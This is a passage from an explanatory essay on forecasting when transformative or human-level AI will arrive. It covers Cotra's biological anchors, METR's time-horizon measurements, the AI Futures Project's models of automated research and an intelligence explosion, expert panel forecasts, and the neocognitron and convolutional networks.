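Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast on this idea in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). According to *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, she defines transformative AI (TAI) as a model that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did when people run many copies of it. Cotra asks how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when a company could afford it.

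### The biological anchors

Nobody knew how much training a transformative model would need, so Cotra used the brain's history for comparison. She considered six possible answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP with 2020 methods | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% |
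| The genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor supposes that a machine learns as efficiently as a person, give or take a constant factor. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because machines need much more practice than people. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then reduces the probability of the lowest totals, since companies could already afford training runs of that size and would have made a fortune if those runs had worked. This raises the median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

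For evolution, she adds up the computing in the nervous systems of all animals since neurons first appeared. Most of those animals were tiny, so she assumes 10²¹ of them alive at any time, each doing as much computing as a small worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is the computing power it would take to search for intelligence as blindly as natural selection did. Cotra thinks programmers could search more efficiently, because they can use smaller populations and clearer tests than survival. But *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra* points out that she counts the computation in the animals' brains but not what it would take to simulate their environment. That could add greatly to the total, so 10⁴¹ is not a safe upper limit.

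The brain-like networks take only their size from biology. Cotra assumes a model that does 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-speed thought, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineers usually build less efficient things than nature does. Networks of that time used a fairly regular amount of computation per parameter, which implies about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Experiments with existing networks then suggest how many training examples a model of that size needs:

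training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Cotra calls the seconds per example the horizon, meaning how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. That is clear almost immediately for a program that predicts the next word, but one that learns a new profession might have to practise for months first. She considered horizons from a second to many years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

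The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a long horizon but has only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The count is based on the genome because evolution had to find a good genome rather than set every synapse. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact network, since they would have to learn how the genome builds a brain or find something equally good without that knowledge. The genome anchor is the only one that comes close to requiring the reverse-engineering Kurzweil had in mind, and she gave it a weight of 10%.

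### From an anchor to a date

Take the medium horizon, which Cotra thought likeliest. The middle of its range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. Her median then corresponds to roughly 10¹⁴ examples:

10¹⁶ FLOP per second × 3 × 10⁴ seconds × 10¹⁴ examples = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so this training run would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, more than 3,000 times the world's annual output. She assumed three trends that would make it affordable. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. From 2025, spending on the largest run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two years, with the total reduction for this anchor capped at a factor of 1,000.

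Suppose the largest run in 2025 costs $1 billion. If a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP that year, the run gets 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement is about 75 million times larger, a gap of 26 doublings. The three trends together add 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.4 doublings a year, so the largest run would meet the requirement after about 19 years, in 2044.

Cotra did this for every anchor and weighted the results. The model gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The median is later than 2044 because some anchors imply far more computation and because she assigned a 10% probability to all of them being too low.

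Someone can accept Cotra's inputs and still reject her premise that enough computation would produce transformative AI. In a forecasting tournament, people with excellent records on other questions estimated future computing prices and spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their estimates into Cotra's model, which gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The median forecaster's own answer was 3.75%. Apparently they doubted the premise, or at least doubted that such an AI would arrive so soon.

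Cotra herself moved the other way in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), which put the median at about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her main reason, unrelated to the brain, was that she now thought an AI that could do most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up the work on everything else. Code is also quick to test, so such an AI might need only a short horizon. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and the methods of 2020 had kept improving as they were scaled up.

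### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and machines use resources so differently that knowing what one needs is very little help in estimating what the other needs. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody could have dated human-level AI by asking when engineers would supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computation required also depends on the method, and nobody knows the method until somebody has made it work. This makes computation an unreliable yardstick too, though it seems better than wattage because it is closer to thinking. He expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

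Yudkowsky's essay opens with an imaginary Moravec who predicts in 1988 that strong AI will arrive around 2010. That is a little unfair, since the real Moravec gave 2010 as the date for a sufficiently fast supercomputer and 2030 for an affordable one. A fairer objection is that he based his dates only on the power of a robot's own computer, even though he expected factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful, to train the software.

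Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave the main reply in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if the methods of 2020 would work when scaled up far enough, the date when someone can afford to do so is a rough latest date for human-level AI, because new methods can only bring it forward. Yudkowsky answered that in that case 2050 should not be the middle of the forecast, and he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

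His objection is very strong against any forecast that relies on running speed alone. It is weaker against Cotra's brain-like networks, because she took the relation between size and training from experiments on actual networks. But she could not measure the horizon in a brain or a machine, and it could change the answer a billionfold, so biology did little to reduce the largest uncertainty in her estimate.

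### When hardware passed the brain estimates

Moravec's price forecasts have been fairly accurate. A V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and did up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP per second. Genewein and colleagues' long-run trend, in which a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, then gives a rough date for each estimate.

| Estimate | FLOP per second | When $1,000 buys it | Hardware that reached it |
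|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | About 2020 | A $6 million university cluster, 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | About 2026 | One V100 chip, by 2020 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | About 2031 | One H100 chip, by 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 2039 | Eight Blackwell chips, by 2026 |

These dates are based only on the chip and its low-precision arithmetic, assuming that one instruction or "calculation" equals one FLOP. A working computer also needs memory, which adds to the cost. Still, a threefold error would move a date by less than three years.

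Moravec's 1988 figure became affordable about ten years before he expected, and his 1998 figure roughly on time. Kurzweil was much too early in expecting a $1,000 personal computer to match the brain around 2020, when $1,000 bought about 1/2,000 of the computing power his own estimate required. He did better on supercomputers, which reached 2 × 10¹⁶ in about 2012 or 2013, two or three years after his date. Most of his error came from assuming that the price of computing would keep halving every year.

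Human-level AI did not arrive soon after machines passed these levels. In 2004, when the university cluster exceeded 10¹³, Moravec's company was building vehicles that navigated by sight, using about as much computing power as he attributed to a guppy. By 2020, when $1,000 bought the same speed, language models could write fluent text and, in Cotra's judgement, were "a little bit useful" for routine programming. By 2026, when $1,000 bought about ten times more, the best models could solve research-level mathematics problems, although they ran in data centres far larger than a $1,000 machine. The forecasts predicted hardware progress well, but they were a poor guide to what AI could do until companies also had enough computing power to train large models.

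### Training runs since 2020

The largest training runs have grown quickly. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on some 24,000 chips. Companies trained the leading models of 2024 on about 100,000 faster chips, possibly with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A site in Abilene, Texas, planned to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Together, those chips would perform about 10²¹ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought there was less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than that to match the brain.

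Cotra estimates that a human brain does 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that much computing, training the 2024 models took about 300 times as much, and a training run at the Abilene site could use 4,000 times as much.

Cotra foresaw most of this growth in hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares her assumptions with Epoch AI's figures and finds that she was fairly close on prices and spending. The computing used for the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. Her large error was to underestimate progress in algorithms, which cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, when she had expected an annual saving of roughly 30%.

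Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not test improvements directly on a system that did not yet exist. Later work found that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. Cotra acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist correctly complained at the time that she had studied the wrong things.

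Multiplied together, the two trends increase effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) about 10.7-fold a year. If algorithms have improved threefold every year since 2020, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 was equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median for the lifetime anchor. No AI in 2024 had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected.

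A run of 4 × 10²⁷ in 2026 would be equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁰. At the same rate of growth, the largest runs would pass the short-horizon anchor in 2027 and the medium-horizon one in 2030. Alexander reports that Tom Davidson's later version of the model gives a similar result, 2030, when rerun with Epoch AI's numbers. The 2027 and 2030 dates depend on growth continuing, and it may not. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of the largest runs rose about threefold a year up to 2022, a rate no company can sustain for very long.

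Alexander thinks the short horizon is already ruled out, because models can do most tasks that take a person seconds and are still not human-level. He seems to confuse Cotra's horizon, which is how long each training example takes, with the length of task that the finished model can do. Developers train language models mainly to predict one word at a time, yet the models have learned to do work that takes people hours, which is, if anything, evidence for the short horizon.

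Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, or 13 factors of ten. At the 1.4 doublings a year in the worked example, each factor of ten takes about 2.4 years, so the lowest and highest anchors are 31 years apart. At 10.7-fold growth a year, they are only 13 years apart. Cotra could therefore be very unsure about the brain and still get a useful date if she was right about the rate of progress, which she had to estimate by studying computers.

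Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. But Alexander points out that the new method Yudkowsky expected has not yet appeared, and that progress has come mostly from scaling up and refining the methods Cotra assumed. Forecasters have nevertheless begun to stop basing their estimates on the brain. The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, estimates the computation required from the length of the programming tasks that models can complete.

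## Forecasts built on trends in AI itself

If human-level software comes from training large models, a forecaster can ignore the brain and study how quickly the models improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes this approach, arguing that AI test results now give better evidence than the brain does of how much computing human-level AI needs. Such forecasts assume that models will keep improving at a rate people can estimate, and that test results are a fair guide to abilities that can't be tested.

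### Time horizon

The most influential test comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes with a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a clear goal that a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, roughly:

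chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *k* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. If *k* is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of *h*.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

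METR originally found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to four months. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and its Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, had one of about 12 hours. The trend does not seem to depend on which tasks are used, at least within software. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set and remeasured 14 models, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error.

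A 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an engineer for 12 hours. The people METR hires are new to the project, so they take longer than someone who works on it every day. Real jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that when METR split its tasks by messiness, every model it had tested by then succeeded on less than 30% of the messier half. Those models are now old, but the objection still applies to any forecast that treats the time horizon as a measure of real work.

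The measurements have also become much less precise, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already looked much too low by March. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12, which equals more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

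### What AI could do in late 2026

By late 2026, AI had solved some famous open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder on LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a year.

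The best models were less impressive at ordinary office research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and 82% is not far from passing, but the test covers work that benchmarks usually leave out.

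METR found a similar contrast in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tests included longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

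Part of the reason is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer in seconds. It is much harder to use for choosing a research project, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

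*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, models would reach a given horizon in real work only about 20 months later than on the benchmarks, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings, at four months each. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. A few months of data from two companies cannot establish a trend, but if the gap keeps growing, forecasts based on time horizon could be wrong by many years.

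### From time horizon to dates

The AI Futures Project turns measurements like METR's into dates in three stages. It first predicts when an AI company will have an automated coder, meaning AI so good that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It then predicts when AI will take over the rest of AI research, and finally how quickly AI that improves itself will become superhuman.

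For the first stage, the forecasters choose a time horizon that they think an automated coder would need, and calculate when models will reach it. Suppose the requirement is an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The requirement is about 645 times longer, which is 9.3 doublings:

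9.3 doublings × 4 months = 37 months, or June 2029

With a doubling time of seven months, the date would be October 2031. On the faster trend, requiring a horizon of three years instead of one would delay an automated coder by only about six months. So errors in the required horizon matter less than errors in the growth rate, unless the right horizon is hundreds of times longer or no finite horizon would be enough.

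The full model lets the doubling time change. Growth may slow down because companies cannot keep increasing their spending on chips and staff as fast as they have. It may also speed up as AI does more of the research. The forecasters expect a further speed-up because an AI that could outperform people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This argument shows at most that growth must accelerate eventually, not that it will do so before 2030, yet it moves the forecast dates considerably. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that replacing his accelerating trend with steady growth delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years.

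The second stage depends on what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. An automated coder can run experiments faster, but a company has limited chips to run them on, so it gains more by choosing better experiments. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI.

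Research taste is the least certain part of the forecast of automated research because it has no test comparable to the measurements of programming, which go back to 2019. The project estimated how fast taste would improve from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. The failures that Epoch AI and METR observed in November, such as sticking to first attempts and designing useless tests, are failures of research taste.

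### Good's intelligence explosion

The third stage is a modern version of an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

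Good showed that a machine of this kind could improve on itself, but not that the improvements would come faster and faster. That depends on whether the machine's growing ability outweighs the growing difficulty of the work. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it does in a month. If each doubling also requires *m* times as much research as the one before, then:

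time for a doubling = (*m* ÷ 2) × time for the previous doubling

If *m* is 1.4, each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months and increase ability about a thousandfold. If *m* is exactly 2, the two effects cancel and AI improves at a steady exponential rate. If *m* is 2.4, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last, and ten take 13 years. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is in effect a claim that *m* is large.

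In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's median estimate was that each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, if better research taste were the only source of improvement. Doublings got faster in 38% of its simulations, and 17% were at least as fast as the example with 0.7. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which makes progress faster than these figures imply. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder, and 60% within three years. The project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

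Several other things could slow an explosion. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million brilliant researchers would have to share them for their experiments. A company also has to train a new model to benefit from a better training method, and that training can take months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to the forecasting model, which made very fast explosions less likely in the forecast. Companies or governments could also choose to stop. None of these obstacles would prevent AI from exceeding human ability, since it already does so in some fields, but they could make the change take decades instead of months.

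### Revisions in 2026

The forecasters revised their dates three times in the eleven months after they published the model. For the first two revisions, their median dates for an automated coder were:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the spring revision. New models had continued the faster trend in time horizon, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The changes in doubling time are based on measurements, while the lower requirement is a personal,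 though reasonable, judgement about one model.

By August the forecasters were uneasy about relying on time horizon because they did not know which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. So they added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the method assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

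Uplift is closer than time horizon to what is being forecast, but estimates of its size differ. In surveys, Anthropic's employees estimated that it had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, although it thought these figures were too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa used the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce to argue that their uplift was plausibly above 2. If the true figure was 1.2 and the other estimates were right, the calculation gives 33 months instead of 21. Even this large disagreement therefore moves the date by only about a year, provided that uplift keeps doubling every five months.

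The forecasters also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. In December 2025 it was about $20 billion a year and growing fourfold annually, which would bring it to $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. Every earlier industry that grew this quickly levelled off long before reaching that size, so this method deserves less weight. All three methods gave similar dates in August. This reassured the forecasters somewhat, but they had chosen many of the inputs by judgement, knowing what the other methods implied.

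The ranges around their medians are also wide. In August Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that none would arrive before October 2070. All these forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The third revision, on 10 November 2026, followed new evidence about how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company.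 It said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

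The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and weaken the finding considerably. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Faster progress also doesn't show that AI caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI had already found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such models improved two to three times as fast as others. Kokotajlo himself suggested in December 2025 that the recent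 speed-up came from companies spending much more on reinforcement learning, and that this spending could not keep growing at the same rate. A temporary boost like this would at first look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis may matter more than the current speed of progress for forecasting an intelligence explosion.

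Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can reasonably trust that METR reported its view honestly and still give that view less weight because they can't check it. Even the public case depends on data that most people could not have collected. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of the released models alone are consistent with a single jump in early 2026 and no lasting acceleration. The case for lasting acceleration depends on the scores of models that Anthropic has kept internal.

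In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of rapid acceleration.

### The forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated how much of the speed-up came from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They consider this far more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because when chips are also scarce, research speeds up by less than the increase in labour.

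Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%. In August he had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. In November all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive during 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

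They based this date on several estimates. When they kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. The median was later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated gave late 2027, and its employees' estimates of their uplift gave mid-2028.

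These methods agree fairly well, but they are far from independent. Nearly all of them depend on Anthropic's data from a period of roughly a year. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, those forecasts would all be too early. The results also depend heavily on where the true figure falls in METR's range. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is making progress only 1.24 times as fast, which is close to what many people had expected.

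The surprise is also a reason for caution. When an uncertain observation has less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues listed possible mistakes in their model but could not settle on an explanation. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they called for a pause or a deliberate slowing of AI development. Their evidence makes automated AI research in 2027 a serious possibility, but it doesn't seem strong enough to make that outcome more likely than not, because models are still poor at choosing and judging research.

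### Why a panel of experts expects a much later date

Other experts expect human-level AI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. In a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted human-level AI in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other forecasting questions, predicted 2047.

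The experts in the survey forecast the arrival of a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as paying people to do the same work. The experts gave the year in which they expected most of the panel to agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. They put the chance of that at 80%, so their conditional 50% chance by 2050 is a 40% chance overall, and their conditional 75% chance by 2065 is a 60% chance overall. Combining the medians in this way is only approximate, but it puts the date for an even chance in the late 2050s.

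A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is therefore a very different event from the one LEAP asked about. Such a system could transform AI research and still be unable to do the work of a family lawyer. But this difference in definitions explains only a small part of the gap. Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard of skill than the panel's 90th percentile, and gave it roughly even odds before 2028.

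LEAP's conditions on price and agreement could add several years. If the first system to meet the standard of skill cost 50 times too much to run, and better algorithms cut that cost threefold a year, it would become cheap enough in less than four years. Most of the panel might take another few years to agree. Together with the extra chance that human-level AI never arrives this century, these differences might explain ten years of the gap between 2027 or 2028 and the late 2050s, leaving around two decades unexplained.

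Some of the remaining gap arises because the experts answered six months before METR's assessment, when Lifland himself expected an automated coder only in mid-2030. They also expected slower progress on tests. The median expert thought a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR reported on 8 May, that would take less than six months if the horizon doubled every four months, and less than ten months if it doubled every seven. The experts also predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and a model had almost reached that before the survey closed. So the panel was probably too cautious about the near future, but this accounts for only about three years of the gap.

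Most of the remaining disagreement concerns the period after AI can reliably do a day's programming. The median expert allowed 20 years between that point and human-level AI, while Lifland and colleagues expect a year or two. People who expect strong feedback think that automated research will soon remove whatever weaknesses remain. AI would then meet every definition of human-level within a short time, so the choice of definition would hardly matter. If feedback is weak, each profession may need its own data, tests and years of work, and a forecaster who asks about every occupation will get a much later date than one who asks about programming. In the earlier example, a thousandfold improvement took 19 months with strong feedback and 13 years with weak feedback, so this disagreement alone could explain more than a decade of the difference between forecasts.

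Forecasters can also agree about future test scores but disagree about dates. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. An expert who thinks success at programming carries over poorly to other work would give a late date even if AI made AI research much faster, because the research would first have to produce ways to train and test judgement. The LEAP figures cannot separate this doubt from doubt about feedback, and many of the experts probably have both.

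## Which findings about the brain have become working software

Forecasters who extrapolate trends in AI assume it can keep improving without help from neuroscience. Kurzweil assumed the opposite in 2002, when researchers had already spent decades trying to turn findings about the brain into software. Some of their programs became very successful, but a program with a brain-like design may succeed for other reasons. Useful questions are therefore whether the finding came before the software, whether removing the part taken from the brain makes the software worse, and whether the software performs as well as rival methods.

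### The visual cortex and convolutional networks

In the 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the two main types they found. A simple cell responds best to a bar at one angle in one place. A complex cell also responds best to a bar at one angle, but responds just as strongly in any of several nearby places. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that each complex cell probably receives signals from several simple cells with the same preferred angle.

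In *Neocognitron*, the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima (1980) built this arrangement into a program that recognises shapes wherever they appear in an image. Its layers alternate between S-cells, named after simple cells, and C-cells, named after complex ones. Each S-cell in a sheet detects the same feature, such as a horizontal edge, in a different part of the image. A C-cell responds if at least one nearby S-cell does, so it keeps responding when the edge moves slightly. The program repeats this pair of layers three times, and the last cells respond to entire shapes.

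The neocognitron learns without labels. Each time a pattern appears, the program picks out the S-cells with the strongest responses and strengthens their active inputs:

increase in connection strength = learning speed × fixed factor × activity of the input cell

This resembles Hebb's rule. The program then makes the same change to every other cell in the sheet, so they all keep detecting the same feature. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether synapses in real nervous systems stay matched this way.

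Modern convolutional networks keep the alternating layers and the copied weights. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. Pooling, which does the job of the C-cells, then takes the largest result in each small area. Copying the weights leaves far fewer to learn. A five-by-five-pixel filter has 25 weights whatever the size of the image, while a single unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 image would need 50,176.

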